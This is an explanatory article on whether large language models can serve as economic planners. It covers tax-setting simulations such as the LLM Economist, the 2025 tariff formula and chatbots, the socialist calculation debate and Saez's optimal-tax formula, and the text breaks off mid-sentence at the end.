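# Can large language models act as economic planners? Their performance, their economic leanings and the evidence so far

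## What does it mean for a language model to plan an economy?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly, and then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers have recently given them economic work that governments normally do, such as setting tax rates, dividing a budget among public projects or predicting whether a policy will raise employment. Most of these experiments use artificial economies or records of past votes and studies.

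"Planning" is a loose word for all these tasks. In the strict sense, central planning means deciding centrally what an economy produces and who gets it, instead of letting market prices coordinate those decisions. Most of the experiments give the model much less control than that. A model that sets an income tax leaves people free to choose how much they work, and a model that comments on a tariff makes no decisions. Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at another, so it helps to separate them.

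### Allocating, setting rules, advising

An allocating planner decides directly where money or goods go. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, took their test cases from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on the public projects they want funded. They told three models (Llama 3.1 70B, a version of it fine-tuned by NVIDIA, and Qwen2.5 72B) to act as a "social planner" and pick the projects that would win the most voter approval within a fixed budget. Each model answered with a list of projects. Each of the 24 cases had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

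A planner that sets rules chooses a tax rate, an interest rate or a voting procedure, and the outcome then depends on other people's choices. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model called the planner agent sets tax policy for everyone else in a simulation. It proposes a schedule of marginal tax rates (the rates on each additional slice of income), simulated workers respond by choosing how much to work, and the planner adjusts the schedule based on the results. It has to account for the workers' reactions, unlike a model that selects projects using ballots already cast.

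In participatory budgeting, a language model can also design the rule that turns ballots into a budget. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, had a model write such rules as code. A search procedure scored each rule and used the better ones in the next round of prompts. The researchers evaluated the results on more than 600 real cases from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. A city could inspect such a rule and then run it without the model.

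As an adviser, a language model produces a forecast, a recommendation or a verdict, and someone else decides. This is probably the most common of the three jobs and the hardest to trace, because nobody has to record that they asked the model.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on goods from dozens of countries. The Office of the US Trade Representative, in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, described each rate as the one "necessary to balance bilateral trade deficits". The algebra behind that is short. Suppose a tariff increase Δτ raises import prices by φ × Δτ, and each 1% rise in prices cuts imports by ε percent. Imports m then fall by ε × φ × Δτ × m. To close the gap with exports x, that fall must equal m − x, which gives

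Δτ = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

The trade office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so both symbols drop out and the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports, as Axios pointed out in *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025). The White House then halved the result and set a minimum of 10%. In Fortune, Confino (2025) calculated the European Union's rate by dividing a deficit of $235.6 billion by imports of $605.8 billion, which gives about 39%. Half of that is roughly the 20% announced.

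Users on X soon noticed that chatbots gave much the same formula. The Verge put the question to that week's versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and Fortune (2025) reported that the answers largely matched the White House's method. Grok and Claude also suggested the halving. Axios got the formula from ChatGPT by asking how to bring a trade balance to zero. ChatGPT also warned Axios that such tariffs would probably cause inefficiency and international backlash, and Gemini gave The Verge a page of reasons why the approach could backfire.

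Fortune called the idea that officials used a chatbot the "best guess so far", while The Verge wrote that it did not know whether they had. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the chatbots were asked for an easy way to drive bilateral deficits to zero and the algebra above leaves few easy answers. A person could well reach the same one without a chatbot. None of these reports produced a document or a witness showing that an official consulted one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denied it, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs*.

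His denial is weak evidence by itself, since officials disagreed about where the formula came from. *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, collects their accounts. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers attributed the formula to "someone else in the administration", and the director of the National Economic Council attributed it to the trade office.

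Reporting from inside the White House points towards a human source for the tariff formula. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) found that aides had spent weeks preparing options and that Trump personally chose the simple formula. The Post could not establish who had proposed it, but noted that it resembled a method his adviser Peter Navarro had published during the first term. A later book by two New York Times reporters, as summarized in Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, says Trump worked out the rates with Navarro and told an aide to "Google" other countries' tariffs. The summary doesn't mention a chatbot, so officials' use of one remains unproven, and Navarro is the likelier source. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026 in a case about emergency powers, according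 to Associated Press' *US Supreme Court strikes down Trump's sweeping global tariffs* (2026).

The way the question shaped the answer matters more for the adviser's job than the origin of the formula. Anyone who asks for the tariff that removes a bilateral deficit assumes that removing it is a sensible goal, and AEI, like many economists, thinks it is not. The chatbots calculated the tariff and added their objections, but an official in a hurry could copy the number and ignore the objections. The number also depended on a disputable input. AEI argued that φ should have been about 0.945, which would have cut the calculated rates to roughly a quarter of their size.

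### The social planner and the planning office

The "social planner" in Damle and Faltings' prompt is a standard figure in economic theory. It is an imagined decision maker who chooses whatever maximizes a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing into a single number. Two planners can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose different policies if they use different formulas. Suppose one policy gives two people wellbeing of 10 and 2, and another gives them 7 and 4. A planner who adds the numbers prefers the first policy, 12 to 11, while one who counts the worse-off person twice prefers the second, 15 to 14.

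*Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice* (Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan, 2009) explains how economists use this planner to study taxes. The planner maximizes welfare under constraints, which largely determine the best policy. If the planner could see each person's ability to earn, it could tax ability directly without giving anyone a reason to work less. In the model that James Mirrlees published in 1971, the planner sees only income, which depends on both ability and effort. A high tax on large incomes then pays for transfers to the poor but gives able people a reason to earn less.

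Even when the goal is fixed, the answer can depend heavily on a technical assumption. Mankiw and colleagues contrast two sets of simulations of this problem. In one, the best marginal rates fell over most of the income range, while in the other, the best rate on high incomes was between 50% and 80%. The main difference seems to have been how many people of very high ability each economist assumed. Data could in principle narrow that gap, but they cannot settle how much a society should mind inequality, which Mankiw and colleagues call a normative question.

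A state planning office, by contrast, has staff, paperwork and superiors. In the Soviet Union it was Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. Linz describes its yearly routine in the encyclopedia entry *Material Balances*: Gosplan sent output targets to enterprises, the enterprises sent back lists of the inputs they would need, and the planners adjusted physical quantities until, on paper, the supply of each good (production, inventories and imports) equalled demand (from industry, households and exports). Prices did not adjust to clear shortages. Managers could earn bonuses of up to 60% of their monthly wage for meeting targets, which they expected to be high, so they ordered more inputs than they needed and understated what they could produce.

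The planner in economic theory has a stated goal and reliable facts, except for any information the theorist deliberately withholds. Gosplan worked from political priorities and from reports by people who had reasons to slant them. Experiments with LLMs mostly resemble the theoretical case, because a researcher writes down the welfare function and software or a data file supplies the state of the economy. That setup leaves out most of what Friedrich Hayek called the knowledge problem, his argument that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people and that nobody can fully collect them.

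### How economic assumptions get into a model

Developers build an LLM in two stages, and users then steer it with a prompt. Each step could bring in economic assumptions.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, point out that this collection includes everyday talk about prices, jobs and bargains, as well as most or all published social science. If an economic claim appears often in that text, the model becomes likely to produce it, whether or not it is true. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

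Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the responses that human raters, or other models following written guidelines, score highly. This process can produce an economic lean that nobody intended. If raters tend to like answers that focus on the poorest households or warn about unintended consequences, the model will learn to give such answers more often.

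The prompt comes last and can override much of what came before it. Horton and colleagues took an existing survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm and asked it of the same model, GPT-4, under six political descriptions, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". They collected 100 answers for each combination of description and price. Under the socialist and leftist descriptions, GPT-4 judged the increases unfair or very unfair, while under the conservative and libertarian ones it was more tolerant.

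A prompt can also imply values without using a political label. Damle and Faltings defined success as total voter approval, so their models earned no credit for spreading projects across different groups of residents. Such a result reflects the researchers' welfare function at least as much as the model's own leanings, and researchers in this field often have difficulty separating the two.

### Two pairs of labels

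Researchers describe these leanings with two pairs of terms that are easy to confuse. The first pair, orthodox and heterodox, mostly concerns how to do economics. Orthodox economics is the mainstream taught in most economics departments, built on optimizing agents, equilibrium and statistical evidence. Heterodox economics covers the schools outside the mainstream, including Marxian, post-Keynesian, Austrian and ecological economics.

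The other pair concerns views of markets and government. A market-oriented view expects good results from markets and limited government action, or favours them. An intervention-oriented view expects good results when government corrects markets or reduces inequality, or favours such action. Someone can expect a policy to have a bad effect and still favour it, for example by supporting a minimum wage while thinking that it eliminates some jobs.

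*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) starts from 10,490 published findings about whether a cause raises or lowers an outcome, and selects the 1,056 (about a tenth) on which the two outlooks predict opposite directions. All of the findings come from leading economics and finance journals, so the dispute is largely within the orthodox profession.

Whether economists are mainstream or heterodox does not settle whether they are market-oriented or intervention-oriented. Austrian economists such as Hayek are heterodox because they distrust much of the mainstream's equilibrium modelling and statistical testing, yet few schools are more market-oriented. A mainstream economist may oppose rent control but favour a carbon tax, on the textbook ground that polluters do not otherwise pay for the damage they cause. A model that faithfully repeated mainstream views would therefore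 look intervention-oriented in a study about carbon and market-oriented in a study about rents, which may explain some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

An evaluation of a language model as an economic planner should cover both how well it plans for the goal it was given and what economic assumptions it makes, since a model can pursue a goal very competently on assumptions that many of the people affected would reject.

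## Does the classic case against central planning hold for a language model?

From 1920 into the 1940s, economists argued about whether a planner could run an economy, in what they call the socialist calculation debate. Opponents of planning made several separate claims, and the computing power developed since then weakens some of them much more than others. It has largely overcome the objection that planners cannot do the arithmetic. Language models also weaken the claim that a planner cannot gather what people know, but mostly for knowledge that people have written down or are willing to state.

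### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with an argument about capital goods, the machines, buildings and materials used to make other things. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) summarize it in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, capital goods cannot have genuine market prices without private ownership of the means of production, and a central planner cannot allocate them efficiently without those prices.

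Suppose a planner wants to irrigate a valley. Steel pipes would take 100 tonnes of steel and 2,000 hours of labour, while a concrete channel would take 300 tonnes of cement and 5,000 hours. Engineers can work out these quantities, but the quantities don't show which option requires society to give up less, because that depends on what else the steel, cement and workers could have produced. A builder in a market economy multiplies each quantity by its price and compares the two totals.

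A language model can help write such lists, and it will also give a price for steel if asked. That price comes from text and data produced in economies where firms buy and sell steel. A planner who abolished this trade would be relying on prices from other countries or earlier years, which would become less accurate as conditions changed.

Planners have a reply to Mises that does not depend on trade. When a computer finds the best plan for a given objective, the same calculation yields a value for every scarce input, which economists call its shadow price. If one more tonne of steel would let the plan deliver three more bicycles, and each bicycle counts for 50 in the objective, the shadow price of steel is 150 per tonne. The planner in the valley could use such prices to compare pipes with concrete, so the absence of trade does not by itself rule out planning. But the computer first needs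 to know the available production methods and the value of every final product, and Hayek's later argument was about that information.

### Lange, Lerner and the groping planner

In the 1930s Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, and Abba Lerner answered Mises by proposing that a planning board set prices and correct them by trial and error. The economist Craig Pirrong explains in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on his blog Streetwise Professor, that they took the idea from the standard theory of markets and gave the state the job of its imaginary auctioneer. The auctioneer calls out prices, adjusts them wherever supply and demand differ, and stops when every market clears. Economists call this process *tâtonnement*, French for groping.

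In an example with one good, buyers want 100 − 2p units at price p and producers supply 10 + p. The board knows neither formula. It announces a price of 20, observes the shortage, and changes the price by 0.1 times excess demand (demand minus supply).

| Round | Price | Demand | Supply | Excess demand | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 | +3 |
| 2 | 23 | 54 | 33 | 21 | +2.1 |
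| 3 | 25.1 | 49.8 | 35.1 | 14.7 | +1.47 |
| 4 | 26.57 | 46.86 | 36.57 | 10.29 | +1.03 |
| Limit | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Excess demand is 90 − 3p, or 3 × (30 − p), so each adjustment closes 30% of the gap between the price and 30. The gap falls from 10 to 7, then 4.9, then 3.43, and after 13 adjustments the price is within 0.1 of its final value. The board has found the price that a competitive market would reach, without asking anyone about their preferences or costs. This explains why many economists took Lange seriously.

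The example works partly because the board picks a small enough step. If it moves the price by 0.7 times excess demand, the price jumps from 20 to 41, falls to 17.9, and keeps swinging further from 30. The board therefore needs a rough idea of how strongly people respond to prices. The example also has only one good. In a real economy, a higher price for bread changes the demand for flour, ovens and butter, and nothing guarantees that thousands of linked prices will all settle.

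The example also assumes that conditions stay fixed while the board searches for the right price. Suppose instead that demand grows by 3 units every round. The market-clearing price then rises by 1 each round, and the board's price settles about 3.3 below it. A shortage of 10 units persists for as long as demand keeps growing, even though the board follows its rule perfectly.

Finally, the example assumes that producers are honest. Suppose they hold back 6 units at every price, so that supply is 4 + p. The board's procedure converges just as smoothly, but to a price of 32 with 36 units sold. Because demand equals supply, the board sees no sign that producers could have supplied 42 units at that price. A private cartel can also hold back supply, but a market at least lets an outsider undercut the cartel and keep the profit.

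AI could improve Lange's procedure mainly through prediction. Between the first two rounds the price rose by 3 and excess demand fell by 9, so a forecaster who assumed a straight line could move the price directly to 30 in round three. Ordinary statistical software can do that. A language model might help earlier, by reading news of a strike or a poor harvest before the shortage appears in sales figures.

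Lange came to think that machines would make the groping unnecessary. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his later description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) notes that defenders of planning have argued since the 1930s that better computers would make it feasible. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, and in the early 1970s Chile built a control room in Santiago to bring together data on factories and materials. Neither effort was a clean test of the idea, because a military coup ended the Chilean project and, according to an IMF article (2025), the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off.

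### The arithmetic is no longer the obstacle

Modern planning software can work in physical quantities, without prices. It starts from a table of how much of each good is needed to make every other good. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel, and households need 95 units of electricity. The economy must then produce 100 units of electricity and 10 of steel, because making the electricity uses all 10 units of steel, and making the steel uses 5 units of electricity. In general, if x is the list of outputs, A the table and d what households need, the planner solves x = Ax + d. Gosplan's staff tried to solve this problem by corresponding with enterprises.

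Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, extended that equation to a plan that a computer recalculates every night, and reported that ordinary hardware could handle up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. A modern economy has far more distinct products than that, but computers have improved since 2020. Samothrakis writes that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue, but grants that the argument about what a planner can know is "still very valid".

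Samothrakis partly answers that argument. Most people put food, shelter, electricity and health care near the top of their list, and their consumption of these changes slowly enough for standard machine learning to forecast. If tastes were instead entirely personal and changed constantly, a market might well beat a plan. Samothrakis therefore proposes planning only necessities and leaving the rest to markets. This is much less ambitious than the planning Mises attacked, so the case for it is better.

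Language models contribute little to this part of the job. Solving a large set of equations is work for a solver, which a language model can call or write code for.

### Hayek and the facts nobody has collected

Hayek's 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society" shifted the debate from whether planners could do the calculations to whether they could gather the information. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu quotes it at length in a 2023 column for Diplomatic Courier. Hayek described the knowledge planners would need as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". In his example, when tin becomes scarcer its price rises, and users everywhere economize on it without having to learn why. He also thought the main economic problem was adapting rapidly to change, which people on the spot are better placed to do. Some of what they know, he argued, "by its nature cannot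 enter into statistics".

That last phrase covers several kinds of knowledge, and language models affect them differently. Much local knowledge stayed out of statistics only because it was in words. Soviet enterprises reported quantities on forms that had no space for comments like "the new supplier's valves leak in cold weather". A language model can read millions of maintenance logs, complaints and delivery notes and turn them into data. Hayek's own examples of local knowledge included half-empty freight journeys and surplus stock that someone could draw on in an emergency. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, using detailed sales data, may now know such things better than a local shopkeeper does.

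A chatbot could also interview every household about what it would give up for, say, a shorter commute, and follow up on vague answers. No ministry could do this on that scale. It is probably the most novel thing language models bring to the debate, because earlier planning software needed people to express their wants as numbers or ballots.

Other knowledge, which economists call tacit, stays out of statistics because its owner can't put it into words, like a machinist's sense that a lathe sounds wrong. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is extracting more and more of it from recordings of people at work, such as eye-tracking data and transcripts, and from sensors in vehicle fleets. Pirrong replies that people learn what an innovation does only by using it, and that most of this learning stays in the minds of the people who do the work. They can both be right, because a model can learn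 from the traces tacit skill leaves, but only after someone has used the skill while a device was recording.

Timing is a weaker objection. Pirrong compares information to a river and says that AI is "bound by history" because it learns from past data. An essay on a University at Buffalo site argues similarly that the information reaching a language model is wrong in amount, kind and timing, and predicts that it always will be. "Always" seems too strong for timing, because a model with access to live data can read this morning's orders even though its training ended earlier. Facts that nobody has recorded, or that do not exist yet, are harder to supply.

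### A model of who should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn Hayek's argument into a mathematical model, which makes it easier to see what would have to change. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Each person chooses how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, like learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the earnings. Someone who owns a café can keep it if the bargaining fails, so they have more reason to put effort into it.

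Two numbers describe the trade-off. The first, λ, is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, is the share of the value of that effort, compared with working alongside headquarters, that the manager could obtain alone. Under the bargaining rule in the model, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to

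λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them.

Multiplying both by 6 gives the condition λ > 1 + 3α. When it holds, central ownership produces more in total, because headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns more. For example, if a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is sure to produce more once coordination raises the productivity of her effort by more than 60%.

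Hayek's argument applies when managers can't pass on what they know. A café is then worthless to headquarters without the manager who knows its customers, so owning both cafés adds nothing to headquarters' work with either manager. Total output is higher when the managers own the cafés. If AI can copy their knowledge into a database, Hayek's argument no longer holds and the condition above applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Some of the research they cite concerns older information technology, so it can't show much about language models.

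The result is about firms and does not easily extend to a whole economy. The café chain still buys coffee and rents premises at market prices, so its head office can work out what its plans cost. If the chain grew until it owned every supplier, it would lose those prices and face Mises's problem. Centralization may also reduce the information available to planners. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that it can weaken people's incentive to invest in their skills. A manager has less reason to develop new insights if headquarters copies them without paying.

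### Reasons to mislead a planner

A planner who asks people for information also gives them a reason to distort it, as Gosplan's dealings with its managers showed. In Samothrakis's system, managers answer questions such as how much milk they need to make a pound of cheese, and Samothrakis assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating. Faster computers would not make that assumption true. The legal scholar Edward Parson reaches the same conclusion in *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing ability. He argues that a version of Max that set production quantities would still fail, because the people carrying out its orders would have their own interests.

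Language models could help catch some lies, for instance by comparing a factory's claims with its electricity use and its staff's messages. They also make lying easier. When two hospitals both need the last scanner, each can have a model write a moving and well-documented appeal. A hospital gives up nothing by exaggerating in an appeal, whereas a bid commits it to giving up something else. This is the main reason to doubt that preferences stated in conversation, however many a chatbot collects, could replace purchases.

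Electricity markets suggest a working compromise between central planning and market bidding. Pirrong describes how American grid operators collect offers from power producers and bids from buyers for each location, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. An optimization program then decides which plants run. Pirrong says this system resembles Lange and Lerner's planner in crucial ways, and a central computer does make the allocation. But the computer relies on information from bidders who can lose money if they misjudge their bids, and it allocates a single product, electricity, which is unusually easy to define and measure.

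### Products that nobody has asked for

Lange's scheme has demand curves only for products that already exist. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension investor APG, makes this its central objection. Consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, and nobody could have measured the demand for one until Apple tried to sell it. On this view, markets create information as well as process it, because entrepreneurs test ideas, most of which fail.

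AI can propose new products too, and APG accepts that it can experiment, but someone must still decide which ideas to fund and when to give up on them. In a market, many investors decide independently, so an idea that ten of them reject can still be funded by an eleventh. A single planner, human or artificial, makes only one decision about each idea. If a country ran its investment through copies of one language model, those copies would tend to share the same blind spots, and good ideas that looked bad to the model might never be tried. A planner could try to copy the market's variety by giving separate budgets to many different models and people, but that would give up much of the central control that defines planning.

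Some defenders of socialism now accept that this is the point in dispute. According to STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), the announcement of an October 2026 lecture by the writer Evgeny Morozov, the debate moved long ago from calculation to creativity and experimentation.

### The argument returns in 2026

The debate reached a wide audience again in August 2026, when the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu argued that AI might make a planned economy possible if it fulfils at least some of its promises. INDEP, a network of planning advocates, published an extract as *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), in which he writes that planning was "never remotely realistic — until now". According to Pirrong, Sandbu expects AI to gather prices from vast numbers of transactions and eventually to do without prices, by "predicting who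 wants, needs or can produce what at what cost". Sandbu's evidence is that online algorithms already guess people's preferences with uncanny accuracy.

Pirrong was scathing, arguing that even a huge data set holds only a sliver of what people use in making decisions, and that firms struggle to learn what their own employees know. His best point is that if AI allocates resources in place of markets, the transactions that produce the prices it is supposed to gather never happen. This seems right for an economy without markets. It has less force against a mixed economy, where a planner could watch prices in the market sector, or against Lange's version, in which people still buy things at prices the board sets. The online algorithms are also weaker evidence than Sandbu suggests, because predicting how people with a limited budget choose among existing products is much easier than deciding how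 much steel a country should make.

Another argument denies that markets now do the job Mises gave them. *Green Energy, AI, and Planning* (Jayadev and Mason, 2026), an essay by two economists drafted in May 2026, before Sandbu's column appeared, argues that finance already plans investment. Jayadev and Mason cite an expectation that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook will spend over $1.5 trillion on data centres in the coming year, a quarter of all fixed investment in the United States. By some estimates, computation costs up to eight times what customers pay for it. Chinese solar manufacturers likewise keep expanding beyond the point where it is profitable. In both industries, they argue, a small group of people decided what should be built and committed resources to it, and any profits will come later, if at all. They quote the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who compared lending to an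 entrepreneur with an order from the central bureau of a socialist state.

Jayadev and Mason argue persuasively that current prices don't dictate large investments. But their evidence also illustrates Mises's point. Chips, electricity and subscriptions all have prices, so anyone can see that AI companies sell computation at a loss. The investors may ignore those losses for years, but they know roughly how much their vision costs, and they may eventually run out of money or patience.

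The idea has its most obvious political appeal in China. *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI Communism"), a Vesti.ru summary in Russian of an August 2026 report in The Economist, says that Chinese economists, some with ties to state planning, seriously consider AI a cure for the inborn defect of socialist economies. The summary also describes a failure from the Soviet five-year plan for 1981–85, when planners arranged mass production of cheap canned seaweed that hardly anyone wanted, and the cans piled up. AI would probably have prevented that particular mistake, since sales figures would have revealed it within weeks, but only if someone had dared to cut the target. The summary describes no trial of such a system, so it is evidence only of interest.

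### What an undecidability theorem could settle

Some opponents of planning want a mathematical proof that it cannot work. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) restates Mises's theory of human action as axioms in formal logic and derives familiar results from them, including the law of diminishing marginal utility. The proof checker Lean has confirmed that the base axioms don't contradict one another. The paper ends by stating a result about planning but leaves the proof to later work.

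The result concerns CALC, their name for the problem of deciding, from a description of an economy and a target, whether some feasible allocation reaches the target. They state that CALC is undecidable, so no single program can solve it correctly for every economy the axioms allow. This is because, once they add production to the axioms, these economies include one for every possible combination of computer program and input. A method that solved CALC for all of them could therefore tell whether any given program will ever stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

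If the proof works out, it will rule out a universal planning algorithm, but it will not show that a computer cannot plan for a particular economy. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program stops, although no general test exists. The result also seems to depend on economies without a fixed limit, and time never ends in these axioms. A plan for a fixed list of goods, counted in whole units over ten years, has a finite number of versions. That number is enormous, but a planner rarely needs the best one, and undecidability has no bearing on how closely a language model could approximate it.

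Undecidability is also no reason to prefer markets. If a computer could in principle simulate all the traders in a market, the market cannot answer CALC for every economy either. Komendarczyk and colleagues present the result as an addition to Mises's and Hayek's arguments, and say that it does not exclude an all-knowing planner.

They also announce a result closer to what Mises had in mind. Their base language can describe each person's ranking of goals but contains no prices. Two people in perfectly symmetrical positions are interchangeable in this language, and no statement in it can express that one allocation is best for society. Adding prices makes such a statement possible. A social welfare function would presumably do the same, since it supplies a ranking for society from outside. Researchers give a planner agent such a function when they tell it what to maximize.

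### Who chooses the goal

Somebody has to choose that function, and better information does not ensure that they choose well. Acemoglu gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. In his view, giving a central authority so much power would be dangerous even if AI could do everything the market does, which he calls "a very big if". He has a related worry about private companies, since a large share of humanity may come to get its information from the same model.

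Parson suggests a more modest job for an AI planner. In the version called "Pigovian Max", markets operate as usual and the AI adds a tax or subsidy to each price to account for harms and benefits that buyers and sellers ignore. (The economist Arthur Pigou proposed such taxes.) If each unit of the good in Lange's example causes 9 worth of pollution damage to other people, the AI adds a tax of 9 per unit. Buyers then pay 33, producers keep 24, and sales fall from 40 units to 34.

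To set that tax, Max has to estimate the damage, but it doesn't need the demand and supply curves, because buyers and producers reveal that information through their choices. New products can still appear without its permission. Parson lists remaining problems, including how much data Max would need, how to preserve variety and innovation, and whether its definition of social welfare could be compatible with democratic control. Even the tax of 9 depends on that definition, because someone has to decide whose losses count as damage and how to value a polluted river.

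## How well do language models set policy in simulated economies?

Researchers test tax planners in artificial economies where simulated people decide how much to work. Many of these researchers follow a design that predates the use of language models as planners.

### A planner trained by trial and error

In *The AI Economist* (2021, published in *Science Advances* in 2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a tax planner by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that earned more. In the main economy, four or ten simulated people move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some earn much more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a marginal rate for every income bracket, and the software shares out the revenue equally.

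Both the planner and the simulated people learn. The people try to maximize their own utility, which rises with money and falls with work, while the planner tries to maximize social welfare. Whenever one side improves, the other side's best behaviour changes, which makes training unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the people practise under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

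"The AI Economist" compares its planner with an economy without taxes, a simplified US federal tax schedule, and economist Emmanuel Saez's 2001 formula for the best tax rates. In a simple economy of 100 people who each make a single decision, the formula's assumptions hold, and the planner learned almost exactly the taxes it prescribes. In a grid economy with four people, the planner beat the formula by 8% on a sum of utilities that gives low earners more weight, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten people, the gains on the same two measures were 2% and 8.6%.

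The formula did worse there largely because it treats each person's response separately. When the tax rate on the most skilled builder rose, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled people earned less even though the rate did not apply to them. High earners also learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the welfare function. The Saez taxes beat the US schedule on the weighted sum of utilities but often lost to it on equality times productivity. The ranking also depends on which responses the simulation leaves out. For example, the simulated people cannot emigrate or hide income. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for real policy. Other researchers have kept extending the design, and *Hierarchical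 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) has several governments compete for capital.

### The formula to beat

Saez's formula is also the benchmark for most of the language-model planners. The *LLM Economist* prints it as

T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

T′(z) is the marginal tax rate at income z. G is the value society puts on an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. If G is 0.2, an extra dollar for them counts as much as 20 cents for the average person.

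Here e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's incomes rise when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. The local Pareto parameter, a, describes the income distribution around income z. It equals z × h(z) / (1 − H(z)), where h(z) is the density of people at z and H(z) is the share of people below it. When a is large, many people would face the higher rate on their next dollar, compared with the number above them who would simply pay more.

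The formula comes from weighing the gains and losses of a slightly higher tax rate on a narrow band of income around z. Everyone above the band pays more. For each dollar they pay, society gains a dollar to share out and loses G, for a net gain of 1 − G. But people inside the band earn less because they keep less of their earnings there, which reduces revenue by a × e × T′ / (1 − T′) for each dollar collected. At the best rate, the gain equals the loss, and rearranging this equality gives the formula.

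With G = 0.2 and a = 2, the best tax rate is 0.8 / 1.3, or about 61.5%, if the elasticity e is 0.25. If e is 0.5, it falls to 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44.4%. An economist who is unsure which elasticity is right is therefore unsure of the best rate by about 17 percentage points. The disagreement can be larger. In the four-person economy of Zheng and colleagues, a standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare when they assumed a value of about 3. With the same G and a, those two values give rates of 31% and 12%.

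The formula also takes e and a as given, although both can change when the tax does. A planner that tries a tax schedule and observes the result does not need to know either in advance.

### Language models as both planner and taxpayers

Seth Karten and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, used this idea in the *LLM Economist*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, acts as both the planner and each of the 100 workers.

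Every worker has a skill level, which works like an hourly wage. The researchers draw these from a curve fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each worker also has a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, or a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. At each step, a worker chooses how many hours to work a week, from 0 to 100. Income is skill times hours, and the software divides all tax revenue equally among the workers.

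The software gives the workers a good deal of help. After each step, it writes a prompt that describes what happened and can draw the conclusion for them. In one example, it tells a worker that cutting hours lowered utility, so hours are too low and should go up.

The planner acts once per "tax year", which lasts a fixed number of simulation steps. It starts from a flat tax or the US schedule and can raise or lower the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores, and the best schedules it has tried so far with their results. The prompt also includes instructions to experiment early in the run and to settle on what worked later. The model's weights don't change during the run, so it learns only through the text of the prompt.

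This arrangement is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers then respond. Suppose a worker earns $100 without tax and $1 less for each percentage point of tax. A planner who ignored this reaction would set a rate of 100%, expect $100 and collect nothing. The rate that raises the most money is 50%, at which the worker earns $50 and pays $25. In the simulation, the planner learns how workers react by waiting a tax year and then reading the results. The game is in equilibrium when no worker would gain by changing hours and the planner cannot do better by changing its taxes, given how workers would respond.

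The planner's score is

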